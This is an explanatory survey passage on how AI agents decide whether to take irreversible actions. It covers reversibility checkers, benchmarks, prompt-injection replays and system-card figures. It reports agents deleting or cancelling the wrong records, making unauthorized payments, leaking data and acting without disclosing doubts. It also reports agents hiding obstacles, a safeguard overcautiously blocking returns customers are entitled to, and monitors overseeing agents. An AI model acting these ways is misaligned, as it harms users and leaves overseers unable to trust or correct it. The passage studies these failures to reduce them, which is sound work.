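### Searching for an inverse

POLAR, the program by Kang and colleagues, labels a call by using five kinds of handwritten recovery rule to look for a sequence of actions that would undo it. In their scores, *w* is again the author's confidence in the rule and *l* is the share of value lost.

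| What the rule describes | Score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Another action exactly reverses this one | *w* | None for airlines, because rebooking a canceled trip creates a new reservation number |
| The action can be reversed while a condition holds | *w*, or 0 if the condition fails | Changing the number of bags on a reservation |
| Another action compensates for this one at a loss | *w*(1 − *l*) | Changing flights, when changing back means paying a difference in price |
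| The action uses something up | 0 | Spending a single-use certificate |
| The action affects something outside the system | 0 | Emailing a certificate, or transferring the customer to a human agent |

Transferring a customer to a human, the last example, is often the most cautious thing an agent can do, but the score measures only whether someone can undo the action.

When an agent proposes a change, POLAR proceeds as follows:

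1. It rebuilds a description of the current state from the database and the calls that the agent has already made.
2. For each proposed action, starting with the most recent, it looks up every rule that offers a way to undo it.
3. It rejects the proposal if the only applicable rules say that the action is irreversible, or if two rules make incompatible claims about the same item.
4. It combines the remaining rules into possible recovery sequences and scores each sequence by its weakest step.
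5. It discards sequences that score below 0.80 and keeps the one with the smallest total loss. If none is left, it refuses the call and records the step that failed.

A person can therefore inspect the reason for a refusal. On the example server, the program would let the agent compress the logs, because it has a rule that unpacking reverses compression. It would refuse to let the agent delete the interviews and report that it found no way to restore them.

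However, POLAR never runs the recovery sequence or simulates the state after the action. It only checks the sequence against the state before the action. It would have approved the Git commit that completed a merge if the author had written a rule that a soft reset reverses any commit. The results also depend heavily on the threshold. In one set of logged airline decisions, every decision had an option that scored at least 0.50, but 37 percent had one that scored at least 0.80 and 18 percent had one that scored at least 0.85. A person chose the threshold and most of the numbers that determine the scores.

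A language model could instead judge directly whether an action is reversible. Kang and colleagues describe an early version of such a critic, which receives the tool's name and arguments and must answer with one word, "reversible" or "irreversible." For their main comparison they used a more elaborate critic, which also received the record of the run and normally made two model calls for each proposed change.

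They tested six models, mostly small, on airline, retail and telecom tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. All six scored higher on the airline tasks with POLAR than with the critic. On both the retail and the telecom tasks, only one did. The two strongest models did better on airline and retail tasks with no safeguard than with either POLAR or the critic.

The airline results also don't show that searching for an inverse caused the improvement. In a separate experiment with a small model, Qwen3-8B, Kang and colleagues switched off every kind of undo rule except exact reversal. The airline rules contain no exact reversals, so the program then blocked nearly every change. The average task score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 when all the rules were switched on. A weak agent may do better simply because it makes fewer changes, which would fit Cuadron and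 colleagues' finding that wrong changes hurt performance but extra lookups do not.

Refusing actions lowered performance on retail tasks. The program most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which customers are entitled to request, because the rules treat them as affecting something outside the system. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, one of the stronger models, averaged 0.455 on these tasks without a safeguard and 0.213 with POLAR.

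### Replaying 2,158 recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi tested their labels on the narrower task of stopping an agent that has come under an attacker's influence. They used recordings of 2,158 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, of which 1,209 were ordinary and 949 included an attack. About half of the runs came from τ²-bench and the rest from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads.

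They went through each recording and noted every call where a given rule would have triggered a request for human approval. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and they could identify the action responsible in 29 of these.

| Rule for when to ask | Attack-linked actions caught, out of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about any action that changes something | 18 | 1,895 |
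| Ask about R2 and above, and treat web requests as possible leaks | 29 | 1,904 |
| Ask about R2 and above, and treat web requests as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The recovery classes caught all 29 actions, 11 more than the read/write rule, but led to nine more approval requests in ordinary runs. The whole difference comes from one modeling choice, the program's rule that web requests become R4 once the agent has read any data. Without that rule, the program caught 18 actions, the same number as the read/write rule, and requested approval only four fewer times in ordinary runs.

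All 11 additional actions occurred in simulated runs of a workplace chat program. Dividing changes into restorable, compensable and irreversible did not help catch them. A read/write rule that counted web requests as changes would presumably have caught them too.

The program also might not stop every attack, even though it covered all 29 actions. Those actions exclude the 18 successful attacks that Waghmare and Sufi could not trace to one action, and all the runs come from one model that is now old. An approval request prevents harm only if the person says no. Nobody answers in a replay, and after a real refusal the agent might have tried something else.

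The classes let an agent make restorable changes without asking, but in these recordings they spared people almost no interruptions. Even when Waghmare and Sufi assumed that the system had saved a copy before certain file edits, which made those edits restorable, only one of the 1,904 requests in ordinary runs became unnecessary.

### The same action with and without a justification

A label that depends only on the action cannot separate justified irreversible actions from unjustified ones, because an attacker can ask for exactly the same action as a legitimate user. Irreversibly deleting the logs is justified if the administrator tells the agent to do it, but not if the agent reads the same instruction in a supplier's email. The tool, the folder and the recovery class are identical in both cases.

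*Same Action, Different Justification*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tests this with matched pairs whose halves end in the same irreversible action, with the same tool, target and parameters. In one half, a chain of verified steps connects the action to a request from an authenticated user, and in the other it does not. A defense separates a pair if it allows the justified action and blocks the unjustified one. The five families of pairs differ in what makes the action unjustified.

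Filters that look for dangerous keywords separated none of the pairs, since both halves of each pair contain the same words. A language model that saw the input and the proposed action separated the pairs in the two families where the user's intention was visible, but none in the other three. In cases that depended on whether anyone could verify the chain of instructions, it failed mostly by allowing unjustified actions. Three stronger models still scored near zero on these cases and on those that depended on how much authority somebody had delegated, because a more capable judge still lacks the information that distinguishes the two halves.

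The same work proposes a defense that receives that information. A trusted part of the system records where an instruction came from, what authority the user delegated and whether the record of steps is complete. The defense then checks whether the action fits the request. It separated all five families, with a typical delay of 0.1 milliseconds. This result is less impressive because the benchmark supplied accurate records of exactly the facts on which the pairs differ. In a company where agents receive requests through email, chat and shared documents, producing those records would be most of the work.

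Related benchmarks also penalize a defense that refuses everything. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) presents the same operation in four contexts, two of which permit it, so always refusing is wrong half the time. Permission may come from an active grant in one context and an accepted handover between colleagues in another, and a reviewer that recognizes only the grant would wrongly block the second. *SudoBench* (2026) pairs an authorized action with an unauthorized one and finds that models sometimes perform neither. Whether models failed to perform authorized actions depended more on how sensitive the material was than on who would receive it, and failures were especially common with personnel, financial and board documents. An R4 label could encourage the same mistake if a model or reviewer treats it as evidence that the action is unauthorized.

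An action can be wrong even if the chain of instructions behind it is verified. Suppose the administrator asks the agent to delete every folder named in a shared list. The request is genuine and the agent has permission, but somebody has added the interviews to the list by mistake. *Same Action, Different Justification* acknowledges that its defense does not check content of this kind. The defense also cannot assess conditions. For example, if the instruction is to delete a folder only if another copy exists, the agent has to check whether there is one.

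## What an agent can know about reversibility before it acts

A recovery class assigned in advance doesn't show whether last night's backup worked. Waghmare and Sufi point out that permission to call a tool also doesn't establish whether anyone can undo a mistake made with it.

An agent about to delete something may be unsure which object the request means, whether anyone still needs it, or whether anyone could restore it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples adapted from the company's incident log. One user said "cancel my job," and the agent searched a shared computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it could have been somebody else's. Another user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server that matched a pattern,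 but a match doesn't show whether a colleague still needs a branch. The Replit agent was mistaken about whether a deletion could be undone when it ruled out a rollback.

The agent needs different sources to answer these questions. On the example server, a list of folders shows whether two are called "interviews." Only the research group knows whether it still plans to use the recordings, and only a test of the backup shows whether it works. Even with the right folder and a perfect backup, an agent can delete something a colleague needs that afternoon, although the backup makes that mistake much less harmful.

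### When an agent may act on a request

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard for when an agent knows enough to act. It draws on presupposition theory, the part of linguistics that studies what a sentence takes for granted. "Delete the old interviews folder" takes for granted that exactly one folder fits the description. If the administrator adds "nobody needs it," the request also depends on that claim.

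An action is licensed if, before the user loses the chance to object, each claim behind it meets at least one of these conditions:

- **Settled:** what the agent has observed shows that the claim is true.
- **Resolved:** the agent raised the claim as an open question, and the user confirmed it or explicitly authorized the action anyway.
- **Disclosed:** the agent told the user about the doubt while someone could still undo the action.

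Let σ be the set of states that fit everything the agent has observed, and φ the set of states in which a claim is true. The claim is settled if σ ⊆ φ, refuted if σ and φ have no state in common, and open otherwise. For example, if a search returns two matching folders, every state in σ contains two, so the claim that only one folder matches is refuted. The agent then has to ask which one the administrator means.

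The standard covers only the claims a request depends on. If the administrator asks the agent to delete the logs and doesn't mention a copy, the agent may be authorized to delete them permanently. Whether a working backup exists matters if the administrator has said there is one, or if the agent plans to delete the logs first and disclose its doubts afterwards, because disclosure justifies the deletion only if the logs can be restored.

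### Two servers that look the same

Suppose two servers store interviews, and a separate machine backs up only one of them every night. The agent can list folders and read files, but it can't see the backup system. If everything it is allowed to read is the same on both servers, it will be just as likely to delete the interviews on the server without a backup as on the server with one, at least until it asks about backups.

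Zhao and colleagues prove this for any agent, however capable or careful. The agent bases its first move on the same instruction on both servers. Whatever it reads, each possible result is equally likely on both servers, and so is each possible next move. The same reasoning applies to every later step, up to the deletion or the first question.

The proof also covers servers that look almost the same. If α<sub>1</sub> and α<sub>2</sub> are the probabilities that the agent acts before asking anything, then

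|α<sub>1</sub> − α<sub>2</sub>| ≤ ε,

where ε is the largest difference between the two servers in the probability of any set of transcripts, a transcript being the record of what the agent has done and read so far. If the only clue is an error message that appears in 3 percent of runs on the server without a backup, the two deletion rates can differ by at most 3 percentage points.

When two servers look identical to the agent but only one has a backup, a stricter prompt or a reviewer working from the same transcript lowers the deletion rate by the same amount on both. These safeguards can make the agent more cautious in general, but they can't make it more cautious on the server without a backup than on the other. That takes new information, either from a tool that can check for a backup or from a person who knows whether one exists.

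### Listing a second record or only counting it

The proof doesn't show that agents use the information they have. Zhao and colleagues tested whether they do, using requests that could refer to more than one record. They wrote 16 templates, such as "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva," and gave each agent a search tool, a tool for opening records and one action tool with a permanent effect. The system prompt stated only the agent's role. They varied what the search returned and ran each agent 80 times per condition.

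They tested 36 earlier agents from many vendors and, separately, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 sol and GPT-6 astra, the newest Claude and GPT models available to them in October 2026.

| Matching records | What the search returned | Runs in which the earlier agents acted | Runs in which the newest models acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | That record | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two | One record, with no sign of another | 79% | 93–100% |
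| Two | One record and a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| Two | One record and a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two | Both records | 20% | 0% |

An agent that sees a count of two has enough information to know it should ask. Most of the earlier agents could report the count correctly when asked separately, and many mentioned it in their reasoning before acting anyway. They acted in 8 percent of the runs in which they opened the second record, compared with 74 percent of the others. This comparison doesn't prove that opening the record made them stop, because a more cautious agent may be more likely both to look and to hold back. The difference between counting and listing is better evidence, since the experimenters controlled what the search returned.

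More reasoning led at least one agent, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, to check more often. At high reasoning effort, it opened the counted record in 95 percent of runs, up from 8 percent at low effort, and it acted in 3 percent, down from 95 percent. When only one record matched, it still acted nearly every time.

When a count indicated a second record, the newest models always opened it and then never acted, but they acted in more than 90 percent of runs when nothing signaled a second record. This is hardly the models' fault, since the search tool's description didn't indicate that it returned only the first match. But the result means that their perfect caution in the other conditions depended on the tool.

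The user's statements also affected whether agents acted, but not always in the same direction. In another set of tasks, the user asked the agent to delete something like a folder and sometimes added that it was empty, while the search result showed that it contained one item. Among 27 agents that reliably acted when the claim was true, the false claim reduced the share of runs in which they acted from 67 to 28 percent, apparently because it gave them something to check. But in the reservation tasks, adding "There is only one" when the count was two raised the share from 65 to 78 percent among 18 reliable agents. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the earlier agents check claims about the record in front of them but trust claims about other records. If so, an agent might not check an administrator's remark that the interviews are backed up, since the backup is somewhere else, though Zhao and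 colleagues did not test this.

They also tried instructing agents to tell the user and ask whenever a description fits several records. When the search revealed the second record only by including it in a count, the instruction reduced how often agents acted from 54 to 9 percent. But 16 of the 36 agents then acted on no more than a quarter of the clear requests, and only seven became selectively cautious. When the search gave no sign of a second record, the instruction made each agent about equally cautious with one record and with two, as the proof predicts.

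### An undo tool and a silent agent

For 13 of the earlier agents, Zhao and colleagues changed the action tool's description to say that the user could undo the action at any time, and added a tool for restoring the record. Some agents that had held back now acted more often. For instance, when a request named a clear record first and an ambiguous one second, four agents' action rates rose by 21 to 44 points.

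An agent can reasonably act first when an undo is available, but the standard requires it to tell the user about its doubt. When the search count included a second record, 12 of the 13 agents acted in at least some runs, and 11 of those 12 mentioned the other match to the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted. The undo tool therefore made agents more willing to act, but it didn't justify acting without telling the user. A user who doesn't know that there were two Sophia Silvas has no reason to restore the reservation before one of them arrives at the airport.

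Disclosure can also be honest but come too late for the user to object. In the runs where Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B permanently canceled a reservation, it mentioned the other matching reservation 63 percent of the time, but only after canceling.

### Changing the wrong customer's account

Zhao and colleagues modified 87 retail tasks from τ-bench to test whether hidden records cause trouble in a more realistic setting. They gave each customer a namesake with the same zip code. The benchmark's lookup tool returns only the first customer who matches a name and zip code. Thirteen earlier agents used this tool while a language model played the customer.

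When the lookup returned the namesake first, the agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations, usually without questioning whose it was. They completed 10 to 12 percent of the tasks, compared with about 65 percent when there was no namesake. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 sol did little better, with 18 wrong-account changes in 80 conversations. When the lookup returned the right customer first, none of the 13 agents changed the wrong account.

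When the lookup returned both customers, agents avoided most of the mistakes, but they often read both profiles and revealed the namesake's details. The best alternative was a lookup that required a street address and returned nothing until the address matched one account. When the customer was truthful and knew the address, this design ruled out changes to the wrong account, and agents completed 66.5 percent of the tasks, about the same as with no namesake. A deletion tool could similarly run only after it had verified a copy.

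Asking the customer helped only if the answer distinguished between the accounts. The two newest models made 14 of their wrong changes after asking about the account. None of the 14 came after an answer that identified the right account, and ten came after an answer that could have fitted either customer.

The experimenters created every namesake, so the figure of one quarter does not estimate how often this happens in practice. They also surveyed 418 lookup tools and found only four that clearly return just the first of several matches. Outside benchmarks, about 40 percent of the tools that limit their results do not indicate that there are more, but nearly all of these return at least ten results, enough to show two customers with the same name.

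### How sure of the backup an agent needs to be

The standard requires an agent to look or ask no matter how unlikely a mistake is, whereas an agent following decision theory would weigh the chance of a mistake against the burden of avoiding it.

Suppose an agent gains 10 points for deleting a folder nobody wants and loses 200 for deleting one somebody wants. It thinks there is a 90 percent chance that nobody wants this folder. It can ask first, which loses 1 point and always gets the right answer. If a backup works, deleting a wanted folder loses only the 5 points it takes to restore it.

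| Choice | Result if nobody wants the folder | Result if somebody wants it | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete it with no backup | 10 | −200 | −11 |
| Ask, then delete it only if nobody wants it | 9 | −1 | 8 |
| Delete it with a backup that is sure to work | 10 | −5 | 8.5 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without a backup, the agent should clearly ask. With a perfect backup, it does slightly better by deleting the folder and restoring it if necessary. If the backup works with probability *q*, deleting the folder is worth

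0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × [5*q* + 200(1 − *q*)] = −11 + 19.5*q*.

This exceeds 8, the value of asking, only if *q* is above 19/19.5, about 97.4 percent. A log entry recording that a backup job ran may not justify that much confidence, since Grigorev's backups disappeared along with the database.

The threshold depends heavily on the other numbers. If the agent were 99 percent sure that nobody wants the folder, it would need to be only about 51 percent sure of the backup. If the penalty for asking were below 0.5, asking would be better even with a perfect backup.

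The agent can also check the backup. If it is 90 percent sure that the backup works, its best choice without checking is to ask, which is worth 8. If it checks, it has a 90 percent chance of finding that the backup works and deleting the folder, which is worth 8.5, and a 10 percent chance of finding that it doesn't and asking instead, which is worth 8. The average is 8.45, so checking is worthwhile if the effort involved reduces the value by less than 0.45. Restoring one file as a test may well take that little effort, although it wouldn't prove that the whole folder is intact.

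The value of 8.5 for a perfect backup holds only if somebody notices the loss in time. If the agent says nothing and the owner has a 50 percent chance of noticing before the backup expires, the perfect backup is no better than one that works half the time. Deleting the folder is then worth −1.25, which is worse than leaving it alone. The silence that Zhao and colleagues observed is therefore harmful even when the undo tool works.

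### The value of waiting to learn

Economists have analyzed the same kind of choice. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in a paper the same year, asked when a society should make an irreversible change to the environment if it might learn more later. Quasi-option value is the value of waiting to learn more before making such a choice.

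Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model with two periods. The owner of some land can develop it now or keep it and decide later. If the owner keeps it, the benefits of each choice become known before the second decision. Let *K* be the later benefit of keeping the land and *D* the later benefit of developing it. The quasi-option value is

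E[max(*K*, *D*)] − max(E[*K*], E[*D*]).

The first term is the average result of learning the facts and then choosing. The second is the result of choosing the option with the best average, without learning them. The difference is never negative, because an agent that learns the facts can always ignore them and make the same choice. The difference doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

For the folder without a backup, *K* is 0 and *D* is either 10 or −200. An agent that learns the answer first deletes the folder 90 percent of the time, for an average payoff of 9. An agent that can't learn leaves it alone, for a payoff of 0. The quasi-option value is therefore 9. Asking a question reduces the payoff by 1, so asking is worth 8. With a perfect backup, *D* is either 10 or −5. The agent averages 9 if it learns first and 8.5 if it doesn't, so learning first adds only 0.5, less than the 1 lost by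 asking. A working backup largely removes the reason to wait because the agent can learn afterwards.

Waiting is not always worthwhile. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty. If the only person who knew what was on the recordings has died, waiting another week may not help. Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD's example is climate policy, where postponing action avoids unrecoverable expenses but allows more warming. On the server, the disk may fill up while the agent waits for an answer.

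In *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, Traeger (2014) distinguishes quasi-option value, which measures only the value of learning, from a related measure in investment theory that gives a net value. If the research group loses 2 by waiting a day for the answer, the quasi-option value of keeping the folder is still 9, but the net benefit of waiting is 7, which is the figure an agent needs when deciding whether to wait.

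Hanemann (1985) notes in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher also assume the information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. But sometimes people learn only by acting. For example, nobody may know who uses an old folder until it disappears and someone complains. In that case, the agent could make the folder unavailable for a week without deleting it, and restore it if someone complains.

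### What questions cost

Questions take up people's time, and *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research showing that the timing of an interruption affects how well people do a task and that they need time to recover from it. In *Value of Information* (2026), Dong, Hu and colleagues had agents weigh the expected benefit of each question against the effort of answering it. In four kinds of task, including flight booking and medical diagnosis, this method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned rules. Agents also respond to being told how valuable a user's time is. In *LHAW* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained more from each question when its instructions described the user as a busy executive rather than a supervisor waiting to help.

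Asking more questions doesn't always produce better results, even when there is no penalty for asking. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that predicts the likely answers to a question and estimates how much they would improve its next action. When planning household tasks, it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of users' preferences, about 6 percentage points more than an assistant that always asked. An assistant trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 percent and asked about five times as many questions.

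The assistant could also consider acting first and receiving a correction. When it was answering ambiguous questions and corrections took little effort, asking first often added nothing. One more message can correct a written answer, but it can't restore the only copy of the interviews once that copy is lost.

An agent might ask fewer questions over time by learning from the answers. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies when this is safe. At each step, the agent either acts or asks a mentor what to do, and every action has some probability of avoiding irreparable harm. The overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these probabilities, so small risks accumulate. An agent with a 99.9 percent chance of avoiding irreparable harm at each step has only about a 37 percent chance of avoiding it over 1,000 steps.

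They prove that, in the worst case, an agent must either keep asking its mentor for help at a steady rate or be nearly certain to cause a disaster eventually, even if the mentor could always avoid one. The agent can gradually stop asking if the mentor's way of choosing actions is simple enough to learn and an action that is safe in one situation is also nearly safe in similar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the second result to environments where actions permanently change what can happen later.

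The similarity condition is hard to meet on a server. Two folders may have almost the same name, size and age even though only one has a backup. Permission to delete one is then poor evidence about deleting the other, unless the agent considers backups when it judges similarity.

### Approval by habit

Frequent questions can also make the answers less reliable. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of requests to run individual commands. Most of those commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Anthropic therefore had an outside firm give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one ordinary request with an obviously dangerous one. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

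Anthropic published these results to support a new default that replaces most approval requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects. Still, the decline within a session is what one would expect if repeated approval becomes a habit.

Smaller and less controlled studies suggest the same. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't give the user enough information to judge it.

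Habitual approval changes the decision about the folder. Suppose a user approves a deletion without thinking with probability *h*, even when somebody wants the folder. Without a backup, asking is then worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200*h* − 1 = 8 − 20*h*.

If *h* is greater than 0.4, the agent would do better to leave the folder alone. At the testers' overall rate of 86.4 percent, asking is worth about −9.3, only slightly better than deleting the folder without asking. But that rate may be too high for a direct question about a folder. Anthropic found that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, so they seem to pay more attention to some requests than others.

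One remedy is to ask for permission less often and give people more information when asking. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests showing whether an action is recoverable and reserving stronger warnings for actions that are hard to undo. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action. A request to delete an interviews folder looks the same whether or not a backup exists. If the agent has checked, it can add that it found no other copy and that a colleague opened the folder yesterday.

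## How often agents take destructive actions in developers' tests

Permission requests help only if people read them, so developers also train models to avoid destructive actions and test how often the models still take them. They publish the results in system cards, which are reports on a new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI has reported tests for destructive actions in several consecutive cards, so readers can compare scores from one model to the next.

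### Leaving a user's edits alone

In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI reports that its programming models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when a user edited files during a run. On the example server, an agent might be reformatting a report when a colleague adds a paragraph to it. If the agent takes the new paragraph for a mistake, it may restore the earlier version and erase the colleague's work.

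To discourage this, OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex with a simulated user who made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and rewarded the agent if it did not revert them. OpenAI also added instructions to its Codex program for the agent to resolve conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

OpenAI then built a test of whether a model preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives scores for four models, along with two measures from a harder test. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

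| Model | Destructive action avoidance | Harder test: perfect reversion | Harder test: user work preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

In the avoidance test, an agent can protect the user's changes by never reverting anything. In the harder test, the agent and a simulated user have both changed files during a long run, and the agent must then undo only its own part, so it has to know which changes are its own. Doing nothing would keep the user's work but leave the agent's changes in place. Restoring the whole folder would remove both sets of changes, as the whole-copy restore did in Waghmare and Sufi's file tests.

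GPT-5.3-Codex received the new training, which rewarded it for leaving edits alone, and it scored well on avoiding destructive actions. But it did worse than its predecessor on both measures of the harder test, so the training apparently didn't teach it to tell whose edits they were.

OpenAI has since also trained its agents on the harder task, rewarding them for reverting their own changes while protecting simulated user work. Between GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5, the score for perfect reversion rose from 0.18 to 0.52, but the score for preserving user work rose only from 0.53 to 0.57. If the scores are shares of runs, GPT-5.5 still lost some of the user's work in 43 percent of them, although OpenAI chose these runs to be difficult.

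A model can also avoid damage by getting very little done. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) therefore adds a combined score for completing the task without overwriting anything the user wanted to keep. Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 versions, scored 0.83 on avoidance alone and 0.44 on the combined measure. In roughly 39 percent of runs, then, it protected the data but failed the task. GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 on avoidance and also 0.44 on the combined measure. The smaller GPT-5.6 versions, Terra and Luna, did worse than Sol on both.

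Sol's lower avoidance score may partly reflect a change in its instructions. OpenAI tested and released earlier models with extra cautionary prompts, but it trained GPT-5.6 to work without them so that the model could act more independently. The difference is also fairly small, and GPT-5.5's own score went from 0.90 in April to 0.88 when OpenAI reported it again in July.

### Asking before payments and messages

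OpenAI also gives its models a confirmation policy, which lists the actions that need the user's approval, such as making a purchase or sending certain messages. Companies that build products on the models can write their own policies. In tests of agents that operate a computer, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.98 for financial transactions, 0.99 for high-stakes communication and 0.93 for other confirmations. These scores have changed little since GPT-5.2 Thinking.

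An agent that asks about everything can more easily get a high confirmation score. OpenAI uses a separate environment to test for agents that request permission when the task is already clear, and it treats these requests as a way of avoiding work. Neither test measures whether the user reads the request.

The results look less reassuring when it is hard to tell what the user has approved. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated offices where agents use email, messaging, web browsers and sales software. The designers used ambiguous instructions, easily confused items and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. They tested GPT-5.6 Sol and its more capable successor, GPT-6 Astra, with and without the confirmation policy.

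| Unwanted outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorized message to an outsider | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Weakened security | 8.1% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

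Sol's 38.0 percent for transactions is higher than its overall rate, so each category evidently has its own set of relevant tasks.

Destructive actions were among the rarest failures. Sol was far more likely to make a payment, leak data or send a message without permission. Many of those acts are just as hard to undo, so counting only deletions would miss most of the irreversible outcomes in these offices.

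The policy reduced Sol's overall rate by more than half but made little difference to Astra. With the policy, Sol still made unauthorized transactions in 7.4 percent of the relevant tasks, although it scored 0.98 on the simpler confirmation test. One possible explanation is that a model can follow a rule about asking for confirmation but miss cases where the rule applies, for instance by wrongly inferring that the user has already approved the purchase.

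### Comparing OpenAI's models with Anthropic's

OpenAI also ran a computer-use safety benchmark on three of Anthropic's Claude models. OpenAI's September 2026 model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists how often each Claude model caused a misaligned outcome.

| Model | Misaligned outcomes, without extra safeguards | With OpenAI's automatic reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | not reported |
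| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | not reported |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

The figures, including Sol's 22.0 percent, cover every kind of misaligned outcome, not only deletions. OpenAI selected the tasks to provoke misbehavior, so the rates are much higher than they would be in ordinary use.

Auto-review is a second model that checks certain commands before they run. Sol's rate was about nine times Astra's without Auto-review and less than two and a half times Astra's with it. Users of OpenAI's products normally have this protection, so the larger gap reflects how the models behave on their own more than how the products behave.

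The comparison with Claude needs more caution. OpenAI gave every model the same simple software for controlling a computer, but it acknowledges the companies' safeguards and computer tools still differed. OpenAI also designed the benchmark and trains its models to be careful with consequential actions, so Astra may have had more practice at this kind of task than Claude. A test by an outside organization would be better evidence of which model is safer.

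Anthropic measured a similar behavior in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model. It called an agent reckless if the agent ignored safety limits that were stated or obvious from common sense, according to the summary *Reckless Agentic Behavior*. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that the model's final version attempted destructive behavior in 0.3 percent of cases in one test, and that it was less destructive in Claude Code than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

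The gap between Mythos Preview's 0.3 percent and Sol's 2.9 percent doesn't mean that Mythos Preview was ten times safer, because the companies used different tasks, and Anthropic's figure counts attempts while OpenAI's counts outcomes. A company could also lower either number by adding easy tasks.

Some of Anthropic's tests are designed to find failures rather than measure how often they happen. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes inventing situations in which an agent's failure could plausibly do harm, then simulating them with an auditing tool called Petri. This can uncover failures that nobody had thought to count. But because the researchers deliberately search for failures, how often they find them is weak evidence of how often they happen in ordinary use.

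A falling rate also doesn't guarantee less damage. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* describes Mythos Preview as Anthropic's best-aligned model at the time and the one that posed the greatest alignment-related risk. A more capable agent can do more harm when it goes wrong, its methods are harder to follow, and people tend to supervise it less. If an administrator trusts a new agent enough to have it handle ten times as many deletions, it will still make five times as many mistakes at half the error rate.

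The September comparison predates Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, and this can delay recovery.

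### Replaying work from inside OpenAI

Tests built to provoke mistakes can't show how often agents make them in normal work. To estimate this, OpenAI uses recordings of its own employees' sessions with programming agents:

1. It keeps the conversation up to the final turn, meaning everything the agent does in response to the last message.
2. It has each model produce a new final turn from the same starting point.
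3. Another model simulates the responses of the agent's tools, using a copy of the code and records from the original session. A deletion therefore doesn't delete anything real.
4. A monitoring model reads the result, including the agent's written reasoning, and assigns it a category and a severity from 0 to 4.

Low-severity behavior includes overstating confidence or claiming success too soon. Level 3 covers acts that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly oppose, such as deleting cloud data without approval, switching off monitoring, or uploading passwords to an unapproved service. Level 4 covers acts that seem to be part of a larger misaligned plan. OpenAI has seen level 4 only in artificial tests of the monitor and in false alarms.

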